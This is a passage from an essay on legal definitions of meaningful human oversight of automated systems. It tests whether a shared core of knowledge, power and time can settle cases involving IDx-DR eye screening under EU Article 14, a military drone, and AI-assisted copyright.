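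Green can accept all of that, because he doesn't call for unsupervised machines. He wants institutions to show that people can oversee a system before relying on them to do it. If an institution can't show this, it should change the system or not use it. The demand is reasonable where results can be measured, as in screening for eye disease. It is harder to meet for a weapon, whose overseers may never learn whom they killed, and it is irrelevant to deciding whether a person wrote a poem.

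### Can a shared core decide a case?

A shared core is the most useful of the four answers to a lawmaker who wants one rule, provided it can settle real disputes. One possible core is that someone must have the knowledge, power and time to make a relevant difference.

A single definition easily settles the cases of the Polish adviser and the sailor, and it would probably settle that of a bank clerk who always follows the credit score. A law that achieved this everywhere would be better than many existing ones.

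A harder case will arise in Europe in 2028, when Article 14 begins to apply to medical devices. Tests like IDx-DR look for eye disease in photographs that no clinician has to read. A primary care doctor can know such a test's error rates and send a patient to a specialist whatever the result, but she can't tell from a single result whether the software has missed something. One lawyer might say that she cannot properly monitor the test, so the clinic needs a specialist to read the photographs. Another might say that her power to refer is enough, as long as somebody tracks the test's errors across many patients.

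Both lawyers can quote the core, so to choose between them a regulator would have to ask which arrangement leaves fewer people blind, taking into account the patients who would go untested if every clinic needed a specialist. The answer depends on the aim in clause 2 and on evidence about the test.

The core can't settle the argument about the drone in the valley either. The drone's commander has knowledge, power and time, and she has used them to limit the attack. People who object to automated killing accept that she had all three, but they think the weapon made a choice that belonged to her.

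In copyright, failing the core requirements for oversight doesn't even rule out ownership. Tomas didn't know how his system worked, so he may fail the knowledge requirement, but he still owns what he painted. And although Jason Allen had the time and power to reject hundreds of Midjourney images, the court still has to decide whether he was the author of the one he kept.
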